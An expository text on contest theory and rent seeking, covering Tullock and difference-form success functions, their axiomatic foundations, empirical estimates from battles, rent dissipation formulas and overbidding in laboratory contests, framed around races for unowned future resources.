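# Contest models, rent dissipation and the paradox of power in races for future resources

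## Contests, rents and the choice between producing and taking

In economics, a contest is a situation where rivals spend effort or money that they cannot recover, and their relative effort decides who gets a prize or how much of it each rival gets. Konrad's *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests* lists advertising, lawsuits, patent races, political competition, sport and war as examples. In a lawsuit, both sides pay their lawyers, and the loser gets nothing for the money. Contest theory studies how much rivals spend, who gains, and how much of the prize's value is left after subtracting what they spent.

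### Two parties and a resource worth 100

Suppose that two parties find a resource worth 100 that nobody owns, and no court or police force has authority over them. They could take half each, but each can also buy strength (guards, weapons, lawyers or whatever else counts) at a cost of 1 per unit. Each party's share is proportional to its strength, so a party with 30 units against 10 gets three quarters. The value at stake, here 100, is the prize, written V in the models. A party's effort is the money it spends on strength, which it can't recover whatever share it gets.

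The rent is the part of the prize that exceeds the cost of bringing the resource into use. If the parties can use the resource at no cost, the whole 100 is rent. If digging it out costs 30, only the remaining 70 is rent and worth competing for. This follows the general usage in economics. Econlib's biographical entry *Gordon Tullock* describes economic rent as what producers receive minus the least they would have accepted. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, use the word more narrowly, for a privileged benefit, such as a monopoly's profit, that open competition would have removed.

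How much should a party spend? That depends on what the other spends. A party's best response is the effort that leaves it with the most after costs, given the rival's effort. For the prize of 100 the best responses look like this:

| Rival spends | Best response | Share obtained | Left after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
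| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 64 | 16 | 20% | 4 |

In one row, 25 is the best response to 25. This pair of efforts is the only Nash equilibrium here, meaning that neither party can do better by changing its own effort alone. A 26th unit of strength would raise a party's share from 50 to just under 51 percent, which brings in 0.98 and costs 1. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) show that under the proportional rule, each of two equal rivals spends a quarter of the prize, whatever its size. Each party in the example ends with 25, although an even split without any arming would have given each 50.

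The even split fails because it is not an equilibrium. If neither party has any strength, one that buys a single unit takes everything and ends with 99 instead of 50. Low spending on both sides is also unstable. At 10 units each, an eleventh unit brings in about 2.4 and costs 1. A promise to stay unarmed does not solve the problem. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe such relations as anarchic, meaning that the parties answer to no higher authority, so a contract binds them only as far as they have the strength to enforce it themselves.

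The result depends on the rule for dividing the prize. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that when shares depend on the difference in strength rather than the ratio, both sides can have good reason to stay unarmed. Hirshleifer also pointed out that a share can be read as a portion of the prize or as a chance of winning all of it. The two are equivalent for a party that cares only about its average gain, but a party that dislikes risk, as Hillman and Long note, will prefer half of the resource for certain to an even chance of all or nothing.

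### Where the ideas came from

The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote in 1906 that people direct their efforts either to producing goods or to appropriating goods that others have produced. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* and Skaperdas and Vaidya's *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (2026) both open with that sentence. Economists then spent most of the century studying production. Hirshleifer complained that the word "war" does not appear in the index of Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics*, long a standard textbook.

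Trygve Haavelmo, a Norwegian economist better known for his work on statistical methods, was probably the first to model the choice between producing and taking, in *A Study in the Theory of Economic Evolution* (1954). Almost nobody built on it at the time, and Garfinkel and Skaperdas find that this part of his work had no discernible impact. Moene (2012), in *Dissimilarities in Economic Evolution*, reads the book as an attempt to explain why some countries are rich and others poor, and builds on it a model in which "grabbing" holds back growth.

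A second line of research began with the puzzlingly small estimates economists made in the 1950s and 1960s of what monopolies and tariffs cost society. Arnold Harberger put the loss from monopoly in the United States at about 0.1 percent of national output, and no figure exceeds 1 percent in a table of such estimates that Gordon Tullock later reprinted. Tullock's *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, published in 1967 and reprinted in 2008, quotes a colleague's warning that someone would soon conclude from such numbers that economics had ceased to matter.

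Tullock answered that the estimates left out the effort and money people spend on trying to win or keep a monopoly. A monopolist charges more than a competitive seller would, so some customers stop buying, and economists counted that lost trade as the social cost. They treated the extra money paid by the remaining customers as a transfer, a loss to the customers and an equal gain to the monopolist. But because that profit can be won or lost, would-be monopolists lobby for the privilege, and the one who has it spends money on keeping it. Hillman and Long explain Tullock's comparison with theft in the same way. A theft only moves money from victim to thief, but all the thieves who hoped for that money have already used up time and tools, before anyone knew which of them would succeed. Tullock extended the reasoning in *The Cost of Transfers* (1971) to charity, bargaining, government redistribution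 and war, and included what people spend on preventing a transfer away from themselves.

Anne Krueger coined the term "rent seeking" in 1974. In 1980 Tullock proposed a formula that converts rivals' efforts into their chances of winning, and contest theory grew out of it. Hirshleifer stressed in the 1989 article that this literature generally took the size of the prize as given and did not explicitly account for what else the rivals could have done with their resources. Between the late 1980s and the mid-1990s, Hirshleifer, Herschel Grossman and Stergios Skaperdas filled this gap and brought the field back to Haavelmo's question, with models in which nobody enforces property rights and everyone divides resources between making things and fighting over them.

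### A fixed prize and a produced pool

Most of the later work varies one of two basic models, which Garfinkel and Skaperdas set out side by side. In the first, already described, the prize comes from outside, the rivals cannot change its size, and the model leaves out how they fund their efforts.

In the other model, the rivals fight over what they produce. Each divides an endowment, R, between production, E, and fighting, F. Their output goes into a common pool, and their relative fighting effort determines each one's share. With endowments of 100 each and the same proportional rule, the rivals would produce 200 without fighting and have 100 each. In the Nash equilibrium, each puts 50 into fighting, the pool shrinks to 100, and each takes 50.

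The two models differ in who bears the loss when a party adds a unit of strength. In a contest for a fixed prize, that party bears all of it. In the model with production, a party that moves a unit from production to fighting shrinks the common pool, but it would have received only half of that unit. Its rival bears the other half of the loss, which gives the party more reason to fight. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) reports that, where the two can be compared at all, the model with production tends to involve relatively more spending on redistribution. The numbers above are consistent with this when fighting is measured relative to what is left to divide. It comes to half of the fixed prize, but to as much as the entire remaining pool in the model with production.

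Hausken (2005), in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models*, stresses that an additional rival for a fixed prize is only another claimant, whereas an additional rival in the production model is also another producer. When a third party joins two rivals, the amount each keeps from a fixed prize of 100 falls from 25 to about 11. In the production model, where the third party brings its own endowment of 100, the amount falls only from 50 to about 33. Under the proportional rule, however, the newcomer does not enlarge the pool that the rivals share, because all three now put two thirds of their endowments into fighting, and the extra fighting uses up exactly the 100 that the newcomer brought.

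Wealth enters only the second model, which includes endowments and production. In the contest for a fixed prize of 100, a party that owns 1,000 and a party that owns 50 both spend 25, because the calculation does not include what they own. The second model is therefore needed to study how rich and poor rivals divide their means between production and fighting. Hausken warns against carrying conclusions from one model into a setting that fits the other, and the warning applies with some force to future resources. Such a resource resembles the fixed prize because it comes from outside and does not shrink when the rivals neglect production. Yet the rivals must build their strength from what they own now. If the prize is worth 10,000 and each of two rivals owns 100, each spends 2,500 under the fixed-prize calculation, twenty-five times what it owns.

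### Conflict, pure conflict and resources without an owner

Lawsuits, lobbying and wars belong in one theory because in each, the parties' efforts work against one another. In ordinary production, inputs help one another, as when a better machine makes a worker's hour more valuable. Skaperdas and Vaidya define conflict as an interaction in which two or more parties choose costly inputs that combine against one another, so that each side's input partly undoes the effect of the other's. This definition includes two states that arm but never fight, and two firms that hire lobbyists on opposite sides of a bill.

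They reserve the term "pure conflict" for cases that meet a further condition: the efforts bring no benefit to third parties. A football match does not qualify, because harder play gives the spectators a better game. Neither does a competition for promotion, because the employer gets the extra work. In an earlier handbook introduction, *Economic Perspectives on Peace and Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2011) required both conditions for anything to count as conflict. The newer, wider definition covers more of economic life, but the rivals' combined efforts can be counted entirely as waste only in pure conflict.

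Spending on a contest is often partly productive. Money spent on a lawsuit helps the court discover the truth, though Skaperdas and Vaidya point out that rich parties also pay for misinformation, as the tobacco industry did. Skaperdas and Vaidya also grant that arming has useful by-products, since the internet and computers have roots in military research, but they reply that a society that wants civilian technology could fund civilian research directly. That is a good argument against arming for the sake of inventions, but a strict count of waste would still have to subtract the value of the by-products.

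Unowned resources that people will be able to reach only in the future fit the wider definition closely. Ownership, backed by courts or police, ordinarily settles who gets what. No existing title limits what a rival may claim of an unowned resource, and if nobody can enforce an agreement on shares, it holds only while each side finds it worth keeping. Each party's expected share then depends on what it could take and hold once the resource is within reach. Strength takes time to build, so the spending starts early, just as Tullock's thieves buy their tools before the theft.

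Undiscovered oil is a present-day parallel. Skaperdas and Vaidya describe how it already contributes to disputes and arming in Central Asia. By their account, the five states around the Caspian Sea still have not agreed on how to divide the rights to explore and drill. In the South China Sea, seven governments contest waters where geologists only suspect reserves, and minor armed incidents have already occurred. These examples do not separate the effect of oil from that of older disputes over territory and rank. The evidence is firmer for oil that has been found. Skaperdas and Vaidya cite a study of 193 countries between 1946 and 2008, in which the discovery of a giant oilfield raised the likelihood of internal armed conflict by 5 to 8 percentage points within four to eight years, from a baseline of about 10 percent.

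A race for such a resource is also pure conflict if the rivals' spending affects only who gets the resource, and not how much of it can be used. Spending on warships fits this description, but a drilling ship that works in deeper water brings up oil that would otherwise stay in the ground, so its cost is part of bringing the resource into use. Many investments serve both purposes, which makes it hard to separate the cost of reaching a resource from the cost of winning it.

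## How effort turns into a share of the prize

A contest success function is economists' term for a formula that converts rivals' efforts into each rival's chance of winning or share of the prize. Splitting a resource in proportion to strength is one of many such formulas. These chances or shares must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and a party's chance or share must rise with its own effort and fall with its rival's. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, compare the formula to a production function, which relates a factory's inputs to its output, except that the contest formula's output is a probability.

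Many formulas meet these requirements, but models of conflict mostly use one of two.

### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula, known as the ratio form, the result depends on how many times larger one effort is than the other:

p1 = x1^m / (x1^m + x2^m)

Here p1 is the first party's chance of winning or share of the prize, x1 and x2 are the two parties' efforts, and m is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in effort affects the result. With m = 1 this is the proportional rule, so efforts of 2 and 1 give the first party 67 percent. The same efforts give it 80 percent at m = 2 and 94 percent at m = 4. If m is close to 0, each party gets about half of the prize regardless of effort.

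In the difference form, only the gap between the efforts counts:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(-k(x1 - x2)))

Here exp is the exponential function, and k sets how much a given gap in effort affects the shares. The table shows the stronger party's percentage share under each formula.

| Efforts | Ratio, m = 1 | Ratio, m = 2 | Ratio, m = 4 | Difference, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 67 | 80 | 94 | 73 |
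| 4 and 2 | 67 | 80 | 94 | 88 |
| 12 and 11 | 52 | 54 | 59 | 73 |
| 1,001 and 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 73 |
| 1 and 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 73 |

If two sides exerting 2 and 1 units of effort each add 10 more, the stronger side's share falls from 67 to 52 percent under the ratio form with m = 1 but stays at 73 percent under the difference form. Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, uses soldiers to show why neither form is entirely believable. One extra soldier surely matters less when 1,001 face 1,000 than when 2 face 1, yet the difference form gives the same shares in both cases. The ratio form gives the same shares for 2,000 against 1,000 as for 2 against 1, although a large army may be able to use its numerical advantage more effectively.

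Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, also objects that formulas based on differences make the chances depend on the unit of measurement. Counting spending in cents instead of dollars makes every gap a hundred times larger. A modeller can correct for this by dividing k by a hundred, but then a value of k, unlike a value of m, can't be interpreted without knowing the unit.

The two forms also differ in when an extra unit of effort helps most. In the ratio form with m at or below 1, each unit adds less than the one before. With a higher m, returns rise at first but start to fall before the party matches its rival's effort. If m = 3 and the rival puts in 100 units, for example, returns peak at about 79 units. In the difference form, they peak exactly where the efforts are equal. Hirshleifer thought this was closer to military experience, in which an army gains enormously by going from slightly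 smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. The curves that the military analyst T. N. Dupuy drew from fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War are generally steepest near equality. Dupuy attributed the small departure from equality to the German army's greater effectiveness per unit.

### What a side keeps if it spends nothing

Under the ratio form, a party that makes no effort loses everything if its rival makes any. Hirshleifer considered this a serious flaw. Nations do sometimes surrender without a fight, and this can make sense even against an enemy that can't be appeased, because the victor still has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists. Under the difference form, a party that makes no effort can still get a share of the prize. At k = 0.04, it gets about 7 percent against a rival's 66 units of effort.

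The same property explains why disarmament can last under the difference form but not under the ratio form. With k = 0.04, a party that acquires its first unit of strength against an unarmed rival raises its share by only one percentage point. For a prize of 100, that gain is worth 1, the same as the unit costs, so for any smaller prize arming costs more than it gains.

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield where both sides are fully informed and their weapons never lose effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited places with refuges, poor information and a victor who tires or gets distracted. By that standard, a resource scattered over a wide, hard-to-patrol area is probably closer to the difference form, and a single well that one garrison can hold to the ratio form.

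### Where the formulas come from

For some time economists used these formulas mainly because they were convenient. Skaperdas (1996), in *Contest success functions*, derived them from general axioms. Corchón lists five. First, any party that makes some effort has some chance of winning. Second, more effort raises a party's own chance and lowers the others' chances. Third, identity does not matter, so two parties that swapped efforts would also swap chances. Fourth, when only some of the parties compete, their chances do not depend on the efforts of those who stay out (independence). Fifth, when one party drops out, the rest keep the same odds against one another (consistency).

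Only one family of formulas satisfies all five conditions. These formulas convert each party's effort into a score in the same way, and a party's chance of winning is its score divided by the sum of all scores. Under the proportional rule, three parties with efforts of 3, 2 and 1 have chances of 50, 33 and 17 percent. If the weakest leaves, the other two have chances of 60 and 40 percent, so the odds between them are still three to two.

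One further condition then determines the form. It is the ratio form if multiplying everyone's effort by the same number must leave their chances of winning unchanged, and the difference form if adding the same amount to everyone's effort must do so.

Skaperdas treats independence from third parties as the key axiom, but it is also the part of the theory most open to attack. Corchón accepts the first four conditions but questions consistency, using the example of a league of three teams in which each pair plays twice. Team 1 always does better than Team 2 in their two matches, and Team 2 always beats Team 3. Team 3 either wins both its matches against Team 1 or loses both, with equal probability. Team 2 comes top of the league if Team 3 wins those matches, and Team 1 does if Team 3 loses them, so each has an even chance of the title. Without Team 3, Team 1 would win every time. Jia and colleagues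 report that some empirical research finds the property violated in many real contests. It seems least safe where three or more powers compete and two of them may combine against the third.

Another derivation of the ratio form assumes that each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, which represents luck, and that the better performance wins. A party with twice its rival's effort then loses only if the rival is more than twice as lucky. For a suitable distribution of luck, this produces the ratio form exactly. Hirshleifer and Riley showed this in 1992 for two parties and m = 1, and Jia later extended the proof to other values of m and any number of parties. Luck matters less when m is higher. The probability that the rival is more than twice as lucky is 33 percent at m = 1, 20 percent at m = 2 and 6 percent at m = 4.

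If luck is added to effort instead of multiplying it, another distribution of luck yields the difference form, and the normal distribution (the bell curve) yields a close relative called the probit. The choice between ratio and difference can therefore depend on how luck grows with the size of the contest. For example, the ratio form suits a storm that sinks a tenth of any fleet, while the difference form suits one that sinks about ten ships whatever the fleet's size.

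### Built-in advantages and the all-pay auction

A defender behind walls, or an army with better rifles, gets more from each unit of effort. The asymmetric version of the ratio form captures this with a multiplier, a:

p1 = a·x1^m / (a·x1^m + x2^m)

With a = 3, equal efforts give the favoured party 75 percent of the prize. To get an equal share, its rival must spend three times as much at m = 1 but only about 1.3 times as much at m = 4, because higher decisiveness (m) magnifies the effect of extra effort but not that of the multiplier (a). Garfinkel and Skaperdas note that the defender usually has the advantage, though not always. Attackers may gain from moving first, but *Modeling “Effectiveness” in International Relations* (2015) finds that this seems to bring little advantage in wars between states and a substantial one in lesser disputes.

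Another variant allows for a draw, in which nobody wins, by adding a constant to the denominator. The constant works like a third contestant's fixed effort. With a constant of 1 and m = 1, efforts of 2 and 1 give the two parties 50 and 25 percent chances of winning, leaving a 25 percent chance of a draw.

As m rises, smaller leads become decisive. A party that puts in 101 units of effort against 100 wins about half the time at m = 1, 73 percent of the time at m = 100 and almost always at m = 1,000. In the limit, the party with the higher effort always wins, however small its lead, and a coin toss settles a tie. Economists call this limit the all-pay auction, because every bidder pays, including the losers, and have used it to model lobbying and patent races. Hirshleifer found the same rule in the combat equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1916, in which the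 larger force, adjusted for fighting quality, is certain to win.

### A certain part or a chance of everything

A party that dislikes risk values a guaranteed share of the prize more than an equal chance of winning all of it, and the gap can be large. Suppose a party with no other wealth values money by its square root, so that each further unit is worth less to it than the last. It values a guaranteed 50 at about 7.1 but an even chance of 100 at only 5, the same as a guaranteed 25. Replacing an equal division of a prize of 100 with a winner-take-all contest at even odds therefore reduces the party's stake from the equivalent of a guaranteed 50 to that of a guaranteed 25, even though neither side has changed its effort.

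The meaning of decisiveness, m, also depends on whether the prize is divided. In a winner-take-all contest, a low m means that chance plays a large part. When the rivals divide the prize, the outcome need not be random, and a low m means only that the stronger party gets little more than the weaker one. The derivation from luck therefore explains only the chances of winning. For shares, Corchón describes an alternative, developed with Matthias Dahm, in which formulas of this kind give the outcome of a standard bargaining model with the parties' efforts as bargaining weights.

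A contest can be winner-take-all even when the prize is divisible. Suppose two rivals fight over a hundred plots of land one at a time, and the result on one plot does not affect the next. A party with a two-thirds chance of winning each plot will end up with between 57 and 76 of them about 95 percent of the time, which is close to a guaranteed share. If a single battle decides who gets all hundred plots, the contest is all or nothing, even though the land is just as divisible.

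### Effort in a land claim, a war and a technology race

Two neighbours who claim the same field in court spend money on lawyers, surveyors and searches for old deeds. Jia and colleagues describe a model of such a trial in which the judge starts with a belief about who is right and revises it as evidence comes in. If more spending reliably produces stronger evidence, the parties' chances follow a ratio-type formula with a built-in advantage, which depends on the judge's initial belief and on who is telling the truth. If spending only raises the chance of finding one particular document, they follow a difference-type formula instead. Where there is no court, effort means guards, fences and settlers, and each side more often ends up with a share of the land. The difference form is plausible for remote land, because a claimant without guards can still use the corners nobody patrols.

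In *Technologies of Conflict*, Jia and Skaperdas (2011) treat effort in war as military capacity, which a state produces from soldiers, weapons, engineers and supply lines much as a firm produces goods. Money matters only indirectly, because it buys these inputs. The advantage of a larger army depends on the kind of fighting. Hwang explains that where every soldier can fire at any enemy, Lanchester's equations make strength grow with the square of numbers, so an army twice as large is four times as strong, but only twice as strong against hidden guerrillas. A single value of m is therefore unlikely to fit all wars, and many wars also need the variant that allows a draw.

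The ratio form has an unusually direct justification in technology races. In a model by Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, which Jia and colleagues summarise, each unit of research spending buys one experiment, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the firm with the best idea gets the patent. If one firm runs two experiments and its rival runs one, each of the three ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the first firm has a 67 percent chance of winning. The ratio form gives the same probability when m = 1. Baye and Hoppe reach a similar result, with m no higher than 1, for a race in which the first firm to make the discovery gets the patent, if the firms hardly mind waiting.

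This result depends on the experiments being independent. If one success makes the next easier, an early lead could count for more than it does in the model. A firm that does no research cannot win the patent, as the ratio form assumes, but it still gets something if it can copy the winner's product. Such a race also need not be pure conflict, because in the first version of the model additional experiments improve the best idea and so raise the value of the prize.

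### Estimates from data

In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of these functions for conflict. Several have appeared since, most based on battles. Hwang used the number of soldiers on each side in 315 battles of seventeenth-century Europe to estimate m at about 0.70, which means that an army twice as large as its enemy wins about 62 percent of the time. For 188 observations from the Second World War the estimate was 3.42, which raises the larger army's chance of winning to about 91 percent.

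The contrast suggests that battles became far more decisive, but the two estimates use different measures. The figures for the Second World War are ratios of combat power, not counts of soldiers. Jia and Skaperdas point out that the coders of this data knew who had won when they judged qualities such as morale. If hindsight influenced the ratings, the estimate of m is probably too high, though Jia and Skaperdas cite evidence that the bias is not severe.

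Hwang also compared the two forms, but only for the older battles, because the later data contain no absolute numbers. The ratio form predicted 67.6 percent of the results correctly and the difference form 65.4 percent. Hwang then fitted a more general formula, in which a parameter of 0 gives the difference form and 1 gives the ratio form, and estimated the parameter at 1.13, with a standard error of 0.22. This is clear evidence against the difference form for these battles, even though the gain in correct predictions is small. *Technology of military conflict, military spending, and war* (Hwang 2012) later used estimates of this kind to study military budgets and the choice between fighting and settling.

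Other formulas fit other data better. Mildenberger and Pietri (2018), in *How does size matter for military success?*, studied 19,229 battles fought in an online game in January 2011, where a computer recorded exactly what each side committed. A relative-difference form, in which the gap between the two sides is measured relative to the size of their forces, did better than the ratio form and two kinds of difference form. Jia found that the probit fitted professional basketball results best. Players risk much less than soldiers or states do, so these results are better evidence about the formulas than about real wars.

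Some researchers study built-in advantages. *Structural Analysis of Tullock Contests* estimates an asymmetric contest model for elections to the US House of Representatives to measure the advantage of sitting members. *The Effective Power of Military Coalitions* estimates how effectively countries turn their resources into fighting power, and finds that demographic and economic characteristics matter more than the type of government. *On the Production of Victory* (Rotte and Schmidt, 2002) finds that numbers remained important in battles between 1600 and 1973, but that better leadership raised an attacker's chance of success by about 45 percentage points and better morale by about 27. A count of soldiers is therefore a poor measure of effort, and its error carries over into any estimate of m based on it.

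Effort also responds to the likely result, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. A basketball team with a large lead rests its best players, so its effort falls because it is winning. Jia dropped every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, along with the last weeks of each season, when some teams have nothing left to play for. Few wars provide enough data to exclude cases in this way. Even with good data, the formulas can be hard to tell apart. Two studies from the 1960s compared the probit with the difference form on psychological data. The probit did clearly better on three data sets in one study and worse on all six in the other. None of these estimates comes from a technology race, so anyone who applies the models to one has to assume a value for m.

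## How much of the prize is spent on winning it

The two equal rivals in the opening example together spent effort worth half of the prize of 100. Economists call this loss rent dissipation and measure it as the rivals' total effort cost divided by the prize, V. For identical rivals, it depends only on their number and on decisiveness, m.

### The formula for identical rivals

Suppose that n rivals each value the prize at V and that a unit of effort costs 1. One of them spends x, and the efforts of the others, each raised to the power m, add up to S. Under the ratio form, this rival is left with

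V · x^m / (x^m + S) - x

It should add effort until one more small unit brings in exactly what it costs. The gain from that unit is the derivative of the first term, so the condition is

V · m · x^(m-1) · S / (x^m + S)^2 = 1

In a symmetric equilibrium all rivals spend the same x, which makes S equal to (n-1)·x^m. Most of the powers of x then cancel, leaving

x = m(n-1)V / n^2

All n rivals together spend n times this amount, so the fraction of the prize they use up is m(n-1)/n. At m = 1 this becomes (n-1)/n, the version that Sheremeta (2014), in *Behavior in Contests*, uses as the benchmark for experiments. For a prize of 100 and m = 1, the results are:

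| Rivals | Each spends | Total spent | Each is left with | Highest m for which the formula holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

Each newcomer leads the others to spend less, but the total still rises. Decisiveness, m, limits how high it can go. At m = 0.5, every total in the table halves, so spending never exceeds half of the prize, however many rivals there are. At m = 2, just two rivals use up the whole prize, because each spends 50 to win an average of 50.

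The fraction (n-1)/n also appears in a different kind of contest. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, study candidates who use up resources to show how able they are, as students do when they collect qualifications. In a simple case with one prize, the candidates waste exactly this fraction of what they stand to gain. The waste rises with the number of candidates and falls with the number of prizes.

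### When the contest is too decisive for the formula

Each rival's net payoff, V/n - x, turns negative once m exceeds n/(n-1). With two rivals and m = 3, each spends 75 by the formula, so together they spend 150 on a prize of 100 and each ends up 25 worse off. Tullock derived this kind of result in the 1980 paper and took it seriously. By Tullock's account, the *Journal of Political Economy* rejected the paper on the grounds that the result could not be true. When business students in experiments at m = 3 did not overspend like this on average, Tullock concluded that they did not understand the game.

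The mistake was in the calculation. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, point out that the formula only finds efforts that a rival cannot improve on with a small change. Above the limit, a rival facing a loss of 25 can do better with a large change, by spending nothing and losing nothing. But if one rival drops out, the other should cut its effort to almost nothing, and then the first should come back in, so no fixed pair of efforts is stable.

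The contest instead has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which each rival chooses its effort at random with fixed probabilities. Baye and colleagues work out a small case with m = 3, a prize of 3 and efforts in whole units. Each of the two rivals spends nothing with probability 1/7, 1 unit with probability 3/7 and 2 units with probability 3/7. Against such a rival, all three choices give the same average gain of 3/14, so there is no reason to prefer one. Together the two spend about 2.57 on average, or 86 percent of the prize. If efforts don't have to be whole units, two rivals together spend the equivalent of the entire prize on average for every m above 2.

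The simplest case is the all-pay auction, in which the highest effort always wins. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, show that two rivals for a prize of 100 each pick an amount between 0 and 100, with every amount equally likely. Spending 30 against such a rival wins 30 percent of the time, so it brings in 30 on average, and any other amount in that range also just breaks even. Each rival therefore spends 50 on average and gains nothing on average, and their combined spending averages 100, the full value of the prize. With more rivals, each tends to spend less, but the average total is still 100.

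In any equilibrium, the rivals' total spending can't exceed the prize, V, on average. Each rival can avoid a loss by spending nothing, so none loses on average. Their combined gain, V minus their total spending, therefore can't be negative on average.

In a single contest, however, total spending can exceed the prize. If the two rivals in the all-pay auction happen to pick 70 and 60, they spend 130 on a prize of 100. In *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* (1999), Baye and colleagues calculated that this happens in exactly half of such contests between two rivals, and that the frequency falls to about 44 percent as the number of rivals grows without limit. An observer who studied only the costliest wars or lobbying battles could easily conclude that the participants had miscalculated, even if all of them had chosen well.

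Governments and firms need not choose their spending at random to produce this pattern. Baye and colleagues mention work by Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale in which rivals have limited budgets and do not know the size of one another's. Spending follows the same pattern there because the budgets vary.

### The assumption that rivals always use up everything

Early writers on rent seeking, including Tullock, Anne Krueger and the legal scholar Richard Posner, assumed that rivals together spend the full value of the prize. They argued that, with free entry, new rivals will join as long as competing for the prize leaves a profit. Hillman and Samet note that this assumption also let economists infer the social cost of a monopoly directly from its profits, without having to find out what anyone had spent.

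The contest model supports the argument when anyone can enter. With m = 1, a prize of 100 and an entry fee of 4, five rivals will enter. Each spends 16 on effort and has 4 left, which just covers the fee. A sixth would make entry unprofitable for all of them. Effort totals 80 and fees total 20, using up the full 100. If only two parties can compete, effort and fees total 58.

In 1985, Franklin Fisher criticised the assumption that rivals use up the whole prize, partly because contests for political favours are often open only to a few people with the right connections. Hillman and Samet replied that in an all-pay auction, even two rivals spend as much as the prize is worth on average. This result depends on the slightest lead being decisive. Hillman and Samet also show that total spending falls short of the prize if the rivals dislike risk or must spend some minimum to take part.

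### Rivals who value the prize differently

A resource may be worth 100 to one party and 50 to another that has less use for it. At m = 1, each party's effort is best when its own valuation times the other's effort, divided by the square of total effort, equals 1. Both conditions hold only if the efforts are in the same ratio as the valuations, here two to one. The parties then spend 22.2 and 11.1, a total of 33.3. Two rivals who both valued the prize at 100 would spend 50 in total.

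Part of this drop occurs because one party has less to fight for. But two rivals who each valued the prize at 75, the same average, would spend 37.5 in total, so the inequality itself also lowers effort. The less interested party holds back, and the other then needs less effort to stay ahead. A built-in advantage has a similar effect. If both parties value the prize at 100 but one gets three times as much from each unit of effort, each spends 18.75, for a total of 37.5.

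The effect is stronger when small leads are decisive. In an all-pay auction where one party values the prize at 100 and the other at 50, total spending averages 37.5, compared with 100 when both value it at 100. The party with the higher valuation never needs to spend more than 50, the most its rival could sensibly spend, and the rival spends nothing half the time.

Lower effort does not always mean a smaller combined loss for the two parties. With valuations of 100 and 50 at m = 1, the parties spend 33.3 on effort, and a third of the resource goes to the party that values it half as much, which loses another 16.7. The total loss, compared with giving everything to the keener party without a contest, is 50, the same as between two equal rivals at 100. The loss falls below 50 only when one party values the prize at more than twice what the other does. A later sale could move the resource to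 the party that values it more, but the prospect of a sale also changes what each party is fighting for. Dari-Mattiacci (2013) examines this effect together with differences in strength.

### What people spend in experiments

In a typical experiment, each participant receives some money and decides how much of it to bid for a prize. Their probability of winning equals their share of all bids, which is the ratio form with m = 1. Edward Millner and Michael Pratt ran the first such experiment in 1989. Pairs competed for $8, so the equilibrium bid was $2 each, and participants bid $2.24 on average.

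Later experiments mostly found a larger excess. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, surveyed 30 of them and found that participants in 28 bid significantly more than the equilibrium amount. The median excess was 72 percent, and the significant excesses ranged from 10 to 256 percent. With a prize of 100, an excess of 72 percent would raise total spending from 50 to 86 between two rivals and from 75 to 129 among four. Duffy, Holdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Selection Pressure in Repeated Contests*, calculate that total spending across the surveyed experiments averaged about 16 percent more than the prize.

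Potters, de Vries and van Winden (1998), in *An experimental examination of rational rent-seeking*, compared the proportional rule with the all-pay auction. In each of 30 rounds, a computer paired Amsterdam students at random and gave each of them 15 points to bid for a prize of 13. Under the proportional rule, theory predicted that both would bid 3. That was the most common bid, but the average was 5.05, and it was still 4.50 in the last ten rounds. Theory was much more accurate for the all-pay auction. Pairs spent 11.9 on average, compared with a predicted 12, and they spent more than the prize in 38 percent of rounds, compared with a predicted 39 percent. According to Sheremeta, other experiments did find overspending in all-pay auctions.

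One explanation for the excess is that people enjoy winning. If a win is worth w on top of the money, V + w replaces V in the formula, so the pleasure of winning would have to be worth 72 percent of the prize to explain an excess of 72 percent. In a 2010 experiment, Sheremeta had groups of four compete 30 times for a prize of 120 and then once for no prize. More than 40 percent of participants still paid to win the last contest. Those who bid more in it also tended to bid more for the 120, though the correlation was a modest 0.31. Some may have been confused or bid because the experimenter asked them to, so the result probably overstates how many people pay for the pleasure of winning.

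Another explanation for overbidding is error. Somebody who picks a bid at random between zero and the prize will usually bid too much, because the equilibrium lies near the bottom of that range. Sheremeta tested this by changing the highest bid allowed in a four-person contest with an equilibrium bid of 22.5. With a limit of 60, where random bids would average 30, participants averaged 29.3. With a limit of 40, where random bids would average 20, they averaged 21.0. Neither limit should have affected someone who calculated correctly. The two experiments in the survey that found no significant overbidding both had low limits relative to the prize.

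Error also helps explain why the excess grows with the number of rivals. In an experiment by Wooyoung Lim and colleagues, the excess was 30 percent with two contestants, 61 percent with four and 230 percent with nine. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reports the same effect in the pooled data, and also that the excess first rises and then falls as participants receive more money relative to the prize.

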